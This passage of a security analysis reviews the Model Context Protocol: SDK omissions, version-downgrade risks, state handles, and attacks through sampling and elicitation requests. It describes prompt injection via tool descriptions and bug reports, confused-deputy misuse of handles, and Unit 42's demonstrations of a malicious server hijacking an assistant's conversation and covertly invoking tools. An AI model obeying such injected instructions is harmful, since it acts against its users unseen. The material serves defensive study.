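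The tool flagged 1,270 clauses as missing across the ten SDKs, from 80 in the Go SDK to 211 in the PHP SDK. To measure its accuracy, experts reviewed 20 flagged and 20 unflagged clauses for each SDK. Of the 200 flagged clauses, 172 were actually missing, a precision of 86 per cent. Of the 200 unflagged clauses, 27 were also missing. Yang and colleagues put recall, the share of missing clauses that the tool found, at 87 per cent.

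Applying each SDK's error rates to its own counts gives about 1,290 real omissions, roughly 1,110 among the flagged clauses and 180 among the unflagged. The headline total is about right because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel, but any single finding has roughly a one in seven chance of being wrong. For the Python SDK, which supplies most of the paper's examples, the chance is about one in three, because only 13 of the 20 flagged clauses were confirmed as omissions.

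The table of results contains several errors. The implemented clauses add up to 1,488, but the printed total is 1,588. The missing optional clauses add up to 995, but the printed total is 1,015. The PHP row accounts for 284 clauses, nine more than exist, while the text gives 202 missing clauses for PHP, which would make the row add up correctly. These errors don't change the overall picture, since nine clauses are less than one per cent of the total.

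The corrected counts do, however, cast doubt on the paper's explanation. Yang and colleagues argue that developers mostly comply with the mandatory core and skip what is optional, and they point out that most omissions concern optional clauses. But most clauses are optional to begin with, so the comparison has to be between rates:

| Kind of clause | Clauses | Checks across ten SDKs | Flagged as missing | Rate |
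|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional MUST | 59 | 590 | 275 | 46.6% |
| Conditional MUST, SHOULD, MAY and similar | 216 | 2,160 | 995 | 46.1% |
| All | 275 | 2,750 | 1,270 | 46.2% |

The tool flagged mandatory clauses as missing about as often as optional ones. The accuracy review did not measure false alarms separately for the two kinds, so the tool may have made more on one than on the other. Still, the figures suggest that the SDKs were simply incomplete, and they give little reason to expect that changing SHOULD to MUST would by itself get a clause implemented.

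### Whether the omissions are exploitable

In the tool's last stage, a language model assesses whether a missing clause would let an attacker control a message's content or timing. If the attacker could control neither, the tool treats the omission as an ordinary bug. The tool classed 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions as exploitable.

A filter that rejects only 5 of 1,270 cases hardly separates dangerous omissions from harmless ones. By the accuracy figures above, about 160 of the flagged clauses were not missing, so at least about 150 of the supposedly exploitable gaps do not exist. The criterion is also very broad, because nearly every clause in a communication protocol concerns the content or timing of a message.

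For example, the specification recommended that the frequency of pings be configurable, but the Python SDK had no setting for it. Yang and colleagues say this could be used to overload the other side. The maintainers accepted the report and labeled it `P3`, which Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* defines as "Nice to haves, rare edge cases". The figure of 1,265 is best read as another count of omissions, and is little help in estimating how many of them an attacker could use.

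### The notice that tools have changed

The paper's main example is the notice that servers declaring `listChanged` SHOULD send when their list of tools changes. In the TypeScript SDK, the code that updates a tool also sends the notice. The Python SDK that Yang and colleagues examined has a function that sends the notice, but adding a tool doesn't call it. They conclude that a malicious server could put instructions into a tool's description without the client noticing, which they call silent prompt injection.

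The attacker in this scenario controls the server and can withhold the notice whatever the SDK does. They can edit the SDK, which is open source, write the messages without one, or leave `listChanged` out of the declaration. Making the notice a MUST would not help, because the attacker could ignore that too. The notice therefore cannot protect a host from this server, even if the Python SDK were fixed.

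Changing a tool description without sending a notice may even put the attacker at a disadvantage. Hosts get tool descriptions from the response to `tools/list`, not from the results of tool calls, so a host that keeps its copy of the list until a notice arrives would go on giving the model the old, harmless description. The attacker needs the host to fetch the list again, and can prompt this by sending the notice. After fetching the list, the host can compare the new descriptions with the saved ones, whether or not a notice came. In the stateless revision of the Model Context Protocol, lists also include a `ttlMs` value, which suggests how long a copy stays fresh, so hosts have a reason to fetch again without a notice.

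The omission matters more when the server is honest. Suppose the company that runs the tracker makes all comments public and rewrites the description of `post_comment` to warn about it. If the server sends no notice, connected hosts may keep giving the model the old description for hours, and the assistant might post something it would have withheld under the new one.

Yang and colleagues advise developers to treat any Python-based server that changes its tools while running as potentially malicious. This rule would flag many ordinary servers and miss every malicious one written in another language.

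The effect of a missing clause depends on whose software lacks it. Adding the clause to the attacker's software would change nothing, because the attacker can remove it again, but an attacker may gain something real if the victim's software lacks it. In another of the paper's cases, the gap was in the victim's software. MCP clients MUST NOT send a server any login token except one issued by that server's own authorization service. The Python SDK's client checked that a token existed and had not expired, but not who had issued it, so a token meant for one server could reach another. Because this gap is on the user's side, a correct SDK would close it even against a hostile server. The maintainers labelled the report `P0`, their highest priority.

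### The reports and the maintainers' reply

Yang and colleagues filed 26 reports: three through the project's private channel for security problems, 20 with the developers of the Python SDK, two with the Go SDK's developers and one with the TypeScript SDK's. The maintainers acknowledged 20: all three security reports, 15 for Python, and one each for Go and TypeScript. They gave five of the Python reports a high priority, three as `P0` and two as `P1`. The five Python reports they did not acknowledge were closed as duplicates of a proposal for conformance testing.

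An acceptance rate of 20 in 26 is good, but it is weak evidence about the other findings. Yang and colleagues describe the 26 as a random sample, yet 20 of them concern Python, which accounts for only 7 per cent of the flagged clauses. They also left all attack details out of the public reports and described the problems as unimplemented clauses. The maintainers acknowledged most of the Python reports by labelling them `ready for work`, which they define as having enough information for someone to start on the issue. They were thus mostly agreeing that the SDK departed from the specification. The three `P0` labels are better evidence of serious problems, since the maintainers reserve that label for severe vulnerabilities and failures of core functions.

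On the missing notice, the security team replied, "We agree that servers should declare this as a best practice." Yang and colleagues count this as a confirmation. It does confirm that the SDK lacked something useful, but "best practice" is an odd way to describe a defence against a malicious server. The reply is consistent with the view that the notice mainly helps servers that intend to cooperate.

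### Conformance tests

The maintainers also invited Yang and colleagues to contribute runnable tests to their conformance testing, in which a program exchanges messages with an SDK and checks its behaviour against the specification. According to the Model Context Protocol's proposal for grading SDKs, the maintainers had scheduled the first tests for January 2026. An SDK must pass every applicable test for Tier 1 and 80 per cent of them for Tier 2, while Tier 3 has no minimum. The tiers also depend on factors such as documentation and how quickly the SDK's maintainers respond to bug reports.

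Model Context Protocol's *SDKs* gives the tier of each official SDK, which can be set beside the number of clauses that Yang and colleagues' tool flagged:

| SDK | Clauses flagged as missing | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 80 | 1 |
| TypeScript | 82 | 1 |
| Python | 93 | 1 |
| C# | 98 | 1 |
| Java | 106 | 2 |
| Rust | 116 | 2 |
| Kotlin | 147 | 3 |
| Ruby | 167 | 3 |
| Swift | 170 | 3 |
| PHP | 211 | 3 |

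The two orders agree perfectly. With four SDKs in Tier 1, two in Tier 2 and four in Tier 3, a random ordering would match the tiers once in 3,150 times. The match suggests that the tool measured real differences in how complete the SDKs were, but it doesn't validate individual findings, because well-staffed projects presumably do better on everything.

Model Context Protocol's *2484 conformance tests required for final seps* now requires a proposal that changes the protocol's observable behaviour to have a test before it can become final. The proposal's sponsor must also make sure that a file lists a check, or a reason for having none, for every MUST and SHOULD in the proposal. A failed check on a SHOULD produces only a warning, and MAYs need no entry. The rule is not retroactive, so the older clauses that Yang and colleagues examined don't need tests, though the maintainers welcome them.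 Requirements that a test program could not observe in the messages, such as how a host displays a consent dialog, are exempt.

An SDK's full score on server tests does not show that its client is secure. In the August 2026 audit described in Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*, the PHP SDK passed all 67 tests of its server functions but only 10 of 50 for its client, mostly because of login failures. A host written with this SDK would lack many of the login checks that protect its users, despite the SDK's perfect server score.

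The suite could also do most for security by testing clients and hosts, because no test can make an attacker run compliant software. A test program could act as a hostile server, for example by sending a sampling request to a host that never declared sampling, and check that the host refuses. The suite is open to any implementation, so a company that builds its own host could run such a test before connecting the host to servers that other people control.

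## Version fallback and the move to stateless requests

MCP's handshake revisions and its stateless revision have different rules on what a server may request and when. A host that supports both has to choose which set of rules to use with each server, and anyone who can influence that choice also influences which protections apply.

### Downgrade attacks

In a *downgrade attack*, an attacker makes two parties settle on a weaker option than the best one they both support. Most research on these attacks concerns TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and its predecessor SSL. *What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) classifies fifteen published attacks. It assumes an attacker on the network between the two parties who can read, change, drop and insert messages.

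In the POODLE attack of 2014, an attacker could force a downgrade just by dropping messages. Some servers handled recent versions of TLS badly, so many browsers retried failed connections with older and older versions. *This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) calls this the "downgrade dance". An attacker could make each newer attempt fail until the browser offered only SSL 3.0, then use a flaw in that version to steal login cookies. SSL 3.0 was nearly 18 years old, but nearly all browsers still supported it, according to Google's *This POODLE bites* (2014). The TLS handshake authenticated its own version negotiation, but the browsers' retries bypassed it.

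The surest remedy was to turn SSL 3.0 off. For anyone who couldn't, Möller and colleagues recommended that the browser add a signal to every retry with an older version. A server that supports a newer version then refuses the connection, because the browser should not have needed to fall back.

*Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) formally defines downgrade security. Nego(*c*, *s*) is the option that a client with configuration *c* and a server with configuration *s* would choose with no attacker present. A session is downgraded if it completes with an honest partner but uses an option other than Nego(*c*, *s*). A protocol is downgrade secure, for a stated set of configurations, if an attacker who controls the network has practically no chance of causing a downgrade.

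By this standard, TLS up to version 1.2 is not downgrade secure in general. The remote login protocol SSH is downgrade secure when the client logs in with a public key, because both sides sign every message that affects the choice. *Transcript-Bound Combiners for Downgrade-Resilient Hybrid Post-Quantum Key Establishment* (2026) notes that TLS 1.3 later adopted similar protections. But Bhargavan and colleagues conclude that if both parties enable a completely insecure option, no cryptographic method can keep an attacker from steering them to it.

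### How a client chooses between the two generations

The Model Context Protocol's versioning page calls the handshake revisions "legacy" and the stateless revision "modern". Software that supports both is *dual-era*. A dual-era client has to find out which of the two a server supports, and how it does this depends on the type of connection.

With a local program such as the file server, the client SHOULD send `server/discover` first. If the server returns its list of versions, the client picks one that both support. If it returns an error that only the stateless revision defines, the client stays with that revision and corrects its request. After any other error, or if no answer arrives in reasonable time, the client falls back to the handshake. The fallback covers both cases because older servers respond to unknown requests with various errors or don't respond at all, according to the Model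 Context Protocol's stdio page.

The official TypeScript SDK sends this first request to a separate, short-lived copy of the server, because some older servers exit when they receive it. A program the deployer approved may therefore start twice per connection, which matters if launching it has side effects.

Over HTTP, the client first tries a stateless request. If the server returns status 400, the client SHOULD read the response body before falling back, because stateless servers also return 400 for several of their own errors. If the body contains a recognised error, the client should correct the request and try again. If the body is empty or unfamiliar, the client should try the handshake, and possibly then the original HTTP transport from 2024.

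| | Stateless-only server | Dual-era server | Handshake-only server |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stateless-only client** | Works | Works | Fails |
| **Dual-era client** | Works, stateless | Works, stateless | Works after fallback |
| **Handshake-only client** | Fails | Works, handshake | Works, handshake |

The official matrix covers seven of these nine combinations. It omits a dual-era server paired with either a stateless-only or a dual-era client, though the outcomes follow from the other rules. An attacker could force a downgrade between the generations only when both programs are dual-era, because every other pair has at most one generation in common.

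That pair could become common, since the TypeScript SDK's new HTTP server component accepts both generations unless its developer turns the old one off. According to Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions*, the SDK's client uses the handshake by default and doesn't look for anything newer. A developer can set the client to `auto`, which tries the stateless revision and falls back if necessary, or pin it to the stateless revision, which prevents fallback.

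Adoption of the new revision is therefore hard to judge from SDK releases. Kale (2026), who builds agent systems, reports in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that all four Tier 1 SDKs supported it by the end of the first day, and infers that its attack surface is already live in production. Kale also names Sentry and Linear as early adopters, so some of that attack surface is surely live. But an application on the TypeScript SDK's default settings still uses the handshake with every server. This is not formally a downgrade, because the application's configuration excludes the newer option, but its users still get the older rules.

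### Who could force a fallback

On an unencrypted HTTP connection, anyone on the network path could make a dual-era client fall back to the handshake by replacing the server's answer with an error the client doesn't recognize. MCP does not sign the messages that settle the version, so it relies on the transport to protect them. HTTPS prevents such an attacker from forging an answer, though they can still delay or cut the connection.

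Over HTTP, a cut connection is not supposed to cause a fallback, which is the main difference from the browsers of 2014. If the TypeScript client gets no answer, it reports a timeout. It also does not treat a server failure or a rejected login as a sign of an old server. The specification is a little looser, because its matrix has the client fall back on any 4xx status without a recognised error, which, taken literally, includes rejected logins.

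Silence or a vague failure might still be enough to trigger a fallback in two cases. The first is in a web browser, where the TypeScript client falls back if the browser appears to have blocked the request under its rules for traffic between sites. It does this because many older servers have permission lists that predate the new headers. Browsers give a page's scripts very little detail about such failures, so an attacker who can only cut connections might be able to imitate one. The second case can occur when a developer uses the stdio message format over a network socket, which the specification permits. If the developer also keeps the stdio rule that a server that doesn't respond is treated as an old one, dropped messages would cause a fallback, much as they did in POODLE.

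A company gateway that decrypts traffic could accidentally force a fallback, for example by rejecting the new headers with a plain HTTP 400 error. Such accidents are probably more common than attacks.

The server can also cause a fallback by behaving like an old server. Encryption doesn't help here, because the server is at one end of the connection. Formal downgrade security wouldn't help either, because it assumes an honest partner.

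An attacker gains little from this fallback compared with POODLE, because the MCP version doesn't affect the encryption. Falling back to a handshake revision brings back session identifiers, capabilities declared once per session, and server requests that arrive outside any call. These features are of little use to an outsider, who can't read the session identifier through HTTPS. A malicious server could ask the host to run its model or question the user when no tool call is in progress, but only if the host has declared the relevant feature.

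But a client can keep using the older protocol after the cause of the fallback has gone. The specification recommends that clients remember a server's protocol generation for as long as the local process runs or, over HTTP, for that web address. Clients may keep this record across restarts and are to check again if it fails. With a dual-era server, a record of the older generation never fails, because the handshake keeps working. The TypeScript documentation warns that an outdated record "succeeds silently" and advises hosts to date their records and let them expire. The compatibility rules also lack an equivalent of the signal that Möller and colleagues recommended for TLS, so a dual-era server can't distinguish an old client from a new one that has fallen back. Pinning the client to the stateless revision avoids the problem if the server is known to support it.

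Nobody appears to have published a test of any of this. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) includes version downgrade among its 25 classes of attack, but it is one of two classes for which the study ran no scenario. Shaikh and Montaruli reclassified their candidate scenario as authority spoofing because it worked by getting models to accept a false mark of authority, not by exploiting version negotiation. All their servers ran locally over stdio, and they used models as served on 22–24 July 2026, just before the stateless revision came out. Their results therefore can't show whether fallback is safe.

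### What the stateless revision removed

The Agentic AI Foundation notes that session identifiers were optional under revision 2025-11-25. A server could issue one to keep track of a client and require it on every later message. An operator running several copies of such a server had to share session data among them or keep sending each client to the same copy. The stateless revision removed sessions, the handshake and free-standing server requests, so any copy can answer any request.

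Akamai, which sells web and API security, welcomed these removals before the final release. In *The New MCP Specification*, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri write that anyone who obtained a session identifier could impersonate a logged-in user, and that the new revision eliminates this attack. That is true of stateless connections, but a dual-era server may still issue session identifiers to older clients.

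A new policy on deprecated features gives roots, sampling and logging their twelve-month window. It lasts until at least 28 July 2027, and removing any of the three will also require a separate proposal. The handshake and sessions were removed from the specification immediately, without such a window, in what the Model Context Protocol's release-candidate announcement describes as a necessary "clean break". However, anyone can still support the older revisions, and the compatibility rules set no date by which servers must stop. The 2024 HTTP transport, deprecated in March 2025, still has its own fallback procedure in the July 2026 text.

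### State handles

A *state handle* is an identifier that a server issues in place of a session. Suppose the issue tracker adds one tool that collects edits to many issues and another that applies them all at once. The first tool returns a handle for the batch, and the model passes it to the second as an ordinary argument. Alexander (2026) proposed this design in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*. The maintainers argue that handles are often better than sessions because the model can combine handles from different tools and carry them from one step to the next.

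A handle appears in the conversation alongside text from strangers, such as bug reports, whereas a session identifier travelled in an HTTP header that the model did not need to see. Backslash Security, another vendor, warns that anyone who has the handle can gain access, and Kale describes a handle planted or read through prompt injection as a valid credential. Zavodchik and colleagues are more concerned about servers with predictable identifiers, where an attacker could guess one and gain access to another customer's work.

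These warnings apply to servers that accept a handle without checking who sent it. A server that follows the specification and also checks the caller's login returns an error to a stranger with a stolen handle. A reference design from the Agentic AI Foundation uses 128 random bits, which is ample protection against guessing but doesn't help once the handle has leaked.

Checking ownership doesn't stop an attacker who works through the user's assistant. If text in a bug report causes the model to apply a different batch that also belongs to the developer, the tracker receives a valid login and a handle that the developer is entitled to use. This is a confused deputy attack, and the server can't recognise it. An approval dialog would help only if the developer could tell which batch a random handle refers to.

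Conformance tests won't find servers that skip the ownership check either. The proposal is design guidance, with no required message format and no official test suite, according to *SEP-2567 — Handle Stores*, in the documentation for mcpkit, an independent MCP library.

Servers can also store state with the client. A server that needs an answer in the middle of a call may include a string called `requestState`, which the client is meant to return unchanged with the answer. The host carries this string, so it needn't enter the model's context, but the user's software could alter it. The maintainers' announcement illustrates the feature with a server that asks whether to delete three files. The sample string is unsigned Base64, which anyone can decode and re-encode, and it contains a step number and the three file names. A server that copied this example without adding checks would delete whatever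 files the client listed in its reply.

Zavodchik and colleagues object that the specification warns developers to verify this state but gives them no standard way to do it. The TypeScript SDK now partly addresses this objection. Its migration guide, Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, tells developers to treat the state string as untrusted and to sign it, with the signature tied to the user, the original request and an expiry time. The SDK has a helper for this, but developers have to switch it on, and it doesn't encrypt the contents.

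Long-running jobs under the Tasks extension raise the same question of ownership. The maintainers removed the request that listed all tasks because, without sessions, they saw no safe way to limit the list to each caller's own tasks. Akamai's researchers add that a client can start an expensive job and disconnect, so operators need quotas.

### When headers and body disagree

The stateless revision requires clients to copy the method and the tool's name into HTTP headers, and servers to reject a message whose headers and body disagree. Without this check, according to the Model Context Protocol's page on HTTP, a load balancer might route a message by its header while the server acts on the body. Zavodchik and colleagues warn of this attack, in which a gateway and a server interpret one message differently, but it works only if the server omits the required check. Prompt injection alone can't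 make a compliant host send a message whose header and body disagree, because the client copies the header from the body. The attacker would have to control the client software or send requests directly.

The check protects the tracker company's own gateway well, because the company also runs the server. It gives less protection to an employer that filters what its staff's assistants send to outside servers, because the check runs on software the employer doesn't control. The employer's gateway should therefore compare the headers with the body itself. It also has to decode tool names before applying a blocklist, because the protocol allows the header to encode them.

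Older revisions don't require these headers or the check, so a caller might avoid a gateway's rules by using an older version. The specification says gateways that enforce policy by header SHOULD reject messages that declare an older version or none. This prevents the bypass, but it also blocks every host that still uses the handshake, including those built on the TypeScript SDK's defaults. A company that makes exceptions for such hosts has to inspect their message bodies. For most companies, supporting these hosts is likely to be a more pressing problem than an attacker on the network.

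Servers can also mark a tool's arguments for clients to copy into headers, for example so that a load balancer can route a database query by region. Akamai's researchers point out that a developer might mark a password or an API key by mistake and expose it to every proxy and log along the way. Clients must reject badly formed marks, but the rules cover the header's name, the type of data and the mark's place in the schema, so a client would accept a mark on a password field and copy the password. HTTPS still hides the header from outsiders, but systems that decrypt the traffic can read it, and some of them log headers but not bodies.

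The same researchers warn that a client can put false claims in a message's `_meta` field, such as that it is an administrator. Nothing in that field is signed, so a server has to take the caller's identity and rights from the login token.

### Interfaces that servers supply

Charts, forms and other interfaces from the MCP Apps extension run in a sandboxed iframe, a part of the host's page that the browser isolates from the rest. Tools declare their interface templates in advance, so the host can review them before anything runs. According to the maintainers' announcement, actions started in the interface go through the same consent and audit steps as direct tool calls.

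Zavodchik and colleagues expect these interfaces to bring *stored cross-site scripting* into AI applications. In this long-known attack on websites, someone saves text containing a script, which runs when another person views the text. If the issue tracker displayed bug reports in a panel without neutralising scripts in them, a stranger's report could run code on the developer's screen. The sandbox should keep the script away from the rest of the host, but the script could still show a false login form or send out the panel's contents. Kale stresses that an escape from the sandbox would be damaging because the surrounding application often has access to source code, terminals and other servers.

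Reviewing the template in advance could reveal that it inserts text unsafely, but not the malicious text itself, which arrives later as data. The consent steps also give limited protection, because MCP only recommends that hosts ask before sensitive operations, and a fake form inside the panel can collect a password without calling any tool. Hosts could reduce the risk by labelling each panel with the server it came from and limiting its network access to addresses the deployer has approved. Deployers who don't need interactive panels can leave the extension off.

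## Requests that a server makes of the host

In most MCP exchanges, the host calls a tool and the server returns a result, but sometimes the server needs something from the host before it can finish. If the host has declared the matching capability, the server can ask it to run the model (sampling), question the user (elicitation) or list the folders the user is working in (roots). A deployer may not expect an issue tracker's server to send prompts to the assistant's model or put forms on the developer's screen.

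The table shows what passes in each direction under the July 2026 revision, and the main checks it asks of the host.

| Request | The server supplies | The host returns | The host MUST | The host SHOULD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Messages, a length limit, and optionally a system prompt, model preferences and tools | The model's output, the model's name and usually why it stopped | Respect the length limit; handle sensitive data appropriately | Let a person edit or deny the request and review the output; limit the rate of requests |
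| Elicitation by form | An explanation and a list of fields | The user's answers, or a refusal | Show which server is asking; let the user change answers, decline or cancel | Check the answers against the field definitions |
| Elicitation by web address | An explanation and an address | Whether the user agreed to open it | Show the full address; get consent before opening it | Highlight the domain; warn about suspicious addresses |
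| Roots | Only the request | Folder locations and optional names | Validate the locations; expose only folders with appropriate permissions | Ask the user before exposing them |

A host that silently answers every sampling and roots request therefore breaks no rule about human review. Only elicitation has to involve the user.

### What a sampling request contains

The server writes the whole list of messages that the model will read and gives each one the role "user" or "assistant", so it can invent replies that the model never gave. It can also request a system prompt, which the host may change or ignore without telling the server. The host chooses the model, guided by the server's stated preferences on cost, speed and intelligence.

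The server must set a maximum length for the model's output, and the host must respect it. This maximum does little to protect whoever pays for the model, because the server chooses it. A host that wants to control spending needs its own limits.

The Model Context Protocol page on sampling recommends that a person review the prompt before the model runs and the output before the server receives it. The output may contain information that the server shouldn't have. A request that includes tools can involve several reviews. In the page's example, which asks about the weather in two cities, the user approves the request, the model's tool calls, the continuation with the tool results, and the final answer. Few people would read all four carefully every time.

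### Who wrote the text

Sampling has no role for text written by a server. Even an honest tracker that requests a summary of a thread has to send the request under the "user" role, as the specification's own examples do. Tool results also go under this role, so in a sampling request it shows only that the text is input to the model. But a model generally gives text in the user's role more weight than a document it has fetched, and may treat the text as what its user wants.

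The user may not know that a message came from sampling either. Maloyan and Namiot found that none of the three hosts they examined, Claude Desktop 1.2.3, Cursor 0.44 and Continue 0.9, visibly marked such messages. They don't explain how they produced a sampling message in each host, or whether any of the hosts asked for approval first. These details matter because few clients support sampling, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal to deprecate it, and a host that never runs sampling has no such messages to mark. The finding is best read as a reason to test one's own host.

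Maloyan and Namiot blame the specification as well as the hosts, because it lets servers use the "user" role without requiring hosts to show where the text came from. The elicitation rules support this criticism, because they say a client MUST make clear which server is asking, while the sampling page has no such requirement. Hosts could easily comply with one, since each client manages a single server and the host knows which client received the request.

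Maloyan and Namiot propose tagging each sampling request with the identity of the server that sent it. On a direct connection the host already knows this, but the tag could help if a gateway combined several servers behind one address. Requiring hosts to show users where a request came from would probably help users more.

The host can run each sampling request separately from the developer's conversation, with no access to its history or to other servers' tools. This is a stronger defence than a label on the screen, which doesn't protect the model. By default, a server requests no extra context for sampling. When requests are isolated this way, the model has nothing private to reveal and no way to act, so a malicious server can do little beyond running up costs or generating objectionable text on the user's account. The host also has to treat the output as untrusted if it comes back in a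 tool result.

### Unit 42's experiments

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested sampling in a widely used coding assistant that it does not name. Its researchers built a malicious server with a tool for summarising code. The tool used sampling to produce the summary, and added hidden instructions to the prompt. They demonstrated three attacks:

- **Theft of computing resources.** The model wrote about 1,000 extra words at the user's expense. The assistant condensed the tool's output before displaying it, so the user saw only a normal summary.
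- **Hijacking the conversation.** The model included an instruction in its summary. The summary became part of the main conversation, and the assistant followed the instruction in later replies. The researchers used a harmless change of style.
- **Covert use of a tool.** The model called a tool that wrote a file to the user's disk, and mentioned this only within the text of the summary.

Only the theft of resources depended on sampling. A malicious server could attempt the hijacking by putting the instruction directly in its tool result instead of having the model write it. In the file-writing attack, the malicious server supplied the tool that wrote the file, so it could presumably have written the file without asking the model. Unit 42 notes that the tool could instead belong to another server, such as a file server. That would be much more serious because the attacker would gain access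 that their own server lacked, but the experiment did not demonstrate it.

Unit 42 showed that these attacks are possible in one product but reported no success rates. It noted that a host that displayed the full output would have exposed the extra text. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests, sampling attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of three models.

Unit 42 recommends scanning requests for signs of injection, limiting output length by type of task, isolating requests from the conversation, and requiring approval before any tool runs. Scanning seems the weakest, because a request for another paragraph looks the same whether or not it serves the task. Length limits and isolation don't depend on recognising an attack. For instance, a host could allow a few hundred words for a summary and refuse requests for more.

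### Elicitation and requests for secrets

Elicitation forms can contain only simple fields, such as text, numbers, yes/no questions and lists of choices. Since November 2025, the Model Context Protocol specification has banned servers from using forms to ask for secrets that grant access or authorise transactions, such as passwords, API keys, access tokens and payment credentials. Servers must send the user to a web page instead, so that the secret doesn't pass through the host or the model. A server may still use a form to ask for a name or an email address, and the user may refuse.

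A malicious server can ignore the ban, and its form would appear inside an application that the developer trusts. The rules do not require the host to detect forbidden questions, and it could hardly do so reliably, because the server writes the labels. However, the ban does allow a company to tell its staff never to type a password or key into a form from a tool server, since no compliant server would ask for one that way.

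Web addresses carry a more familiar risk of phishing, because a malicious server can send the user to a fake login page. The Model Context Protocol page on elicitation therefore requires the host to show the full address and wait for explicit consent, and recommends that it highlight the domain and warn about lookalike characters. The user still has to judge whether the domain is genuine, as with a link in an email, but this link arrives in the middle of a task and in an application the user knows.

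The host can't inspect the page on the user's behalf either. It MUST NOT fetch the address in advance, and it has to open the page where neither the host nor the model can read it. These rules protect the user's secrets from the host, but they leave the browser and the user to detect fake pages.

An attacker can also exploit an honest server. Suppose the issue tracker needs access to a user's account at a code-hosting service:

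1. The attacker, who has their own tracker account, starts the process and receives a link.
2. Instead of opening the link, the attacker sends it to another user of the tracker.
3. The victim opens the link, sees the genuine approval page, and grants access.
4. The tracker assumes that the approval came from the person who started the process, and gives the attacker's account access to the victim's code.

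The victim's host takes no part in this, so it can't protect the victim. The server MUST verify that the person who opens the link is the person who started the request, for example by comparing the login in the browser with the login used for the tool call.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed the elicitation identifier, which some servers may have used to protect logins against forged responses. According to Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity*, documentation for the C# and Go SDKs showed developers using the identifier this way. Developers who did so now have to create their own value for this purpose and tie it to a verified user. Descope sells identity services, but the removal itself is in the protocol's list of changes.

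### What roots reveal

In response to a roots request, the host returns only a list of folders, with each folder's location on the disk and sometimes a display name. A location such as `/home/user/projects/myproject` often includes the person's login name and the project name, so the list would reveal both to a remote tracker, though the tracker still couldn't open the folder. A local file server may be able to open it, but could usually find it without a roots request. The Model Context Protocol recommends (SHOULD) asking the user before exposing the list, which seems proportionate to the risk as long as nobody treats the list as a limit on what a server can open.

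### From a server's own request to "input required"

Under the handshake revisions, a server could interrupt an open tool call to send the host a request of its own (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*). This was awkward for servers that ran on several machines, because one machine might send the request and another receive the response. The Model Context Protocol proposal to replace this mechanism gives that problem as its main motive, and reports that very few remote servers used these features, partly because of the problem.

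The proposal illustrates the new pattern with Azure DevOps, Microsoft's project-tracking service, which can require extra details when someone closes a bug:

1. The client calls a tool to mark bug 4522 as resolved.
2. The server replies with `input_required` and a form that asks how the bug was resolved. This reply ends the request.
3. The host shows the form, and the user chooses "Duplicate".
4. The client sends the original call again, as a new request, with the answer attached.
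5. The server now needs to know which bug this one duplicates. It replies with `input_required` again, and includes the first answer in a `requestState` string.
6. The user enters 4301. The client repeats the call with this answer and the unchanged string.
7. The server updates the bug and returns an ordinary result.

The server's first reply would look roughly like this:

```json
{ "resultType": "input_required",
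  "inputRequests": {
    "resolution": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "How was this bug resolved?",
        "requestedSchema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "resolution": {
              "type": "string",
              "enum": ["Fixed", "Duplicate"] } },
          "required": ["resolution"] } } } } }
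```

Sampling and roots requests go in the same `inputRequests` field.

### Which risks the new pattern removes

A compliant server can no longer request that the host show a form or run the model when no call is in progress, or while the host is only fetching the server's tool list. The host can also identify which call led to a request and show the two together, which helps the user judge whether the request makes sense. Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (2026) cites this context as a security benefit.

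The same proposal reports that a search of GitHub found only one project that sent free-standing requests, a contrived example belonging to the proposal's author. The new rule therefore caused honest developers almost no trouble. It may also have stopped few real attacks, though a search of public code would probably not have found a malicious server.

Descope's claim that every prompt a user sees now traces back to something the user started is too strong for AI agents, because the model chooses most of the tool calls. Text planted in a bug report might lead the model to call a tool on a malicious server, which could then reply with a form. That form would trace back to a request from the client, but not to anything the developer wanted.

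### Which risks remain

According to the Model Context Protocol documentation for the Python SDK, the requests themselves have the same contents as before and reach the same functions in the client. A server can still write text in the user's role, and human review of sampling is still only recommended (SHOULD), not required.

A server's reply can also contain several requests. In one example from the Model Context Protocol specification, the server asks the user for a GitHub username and the model for the capital of France. If the host asked for a single approval, a user who only meant to provide the username would also approve the use of the model. Hosts should therefore ask for approval of each request separately.

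Servers may also repeat a request each time the client retries, and the protocol sets no maximum number of rounds. A user who has declined a request five times may accept it just to get on with their work. A host can prevent this by setting its own limit.

Refusing a sampling request has become more awkward. According to the Model Context Protocol's sampling page for revision 2025-11-25, the host SHOULD return an error when the user refuses. The server could then continue without the model. Now the host can refuse by not retrying the call, but then the call never finishes. If the tracker requested sampling only to shorten a long thread, the developer gets neither the summary nor the thread. The host could instead retry the call without declaring sampling. A compliant server then can't request it and has to return either what it can or an error.

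Signing the `requestState` string doesn't prevent a client from sending it twice. A server that uses the string to authorise a one-time action, such as redeeming a voucher, must keep its own record of the strings it has accepted.

### Why sampling and roots still work

The maintainers say they are deprecating sampling partly because it is hard to implement correctly, since a host must handle human approval, model selection, security checks and tool loops. They add that few clients support it and that a server that needs a model can get one directly from an AI company. The Model Context Protocol's deprecation policy also lets them retire a feature because of a security risk they can't fix in place, but their stated reasons have more to do with complexity and low adoption.

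For roots, the maintainers suggest passing folders as tool arguments or resource addresses, or setting them in the server's configuration. Configuration is probably the safest option for a deployer, because a person chooses the folder in advance, whereas the model may choose a tool argument after reading untrusted text. The server or the operating system still has to enforce the choice.

The maintainers decided against turning sampling and roots into optional extensions because many clients and servers already implement them. The Model Context Protocol proposal describes retrofitting the extension rules into existing SDKs as complex and error-prone. During the deprecation window of at least twelve months, new software SHOULD NOT adopt either feature, but existing hosts can continue to answer both kinds of request.

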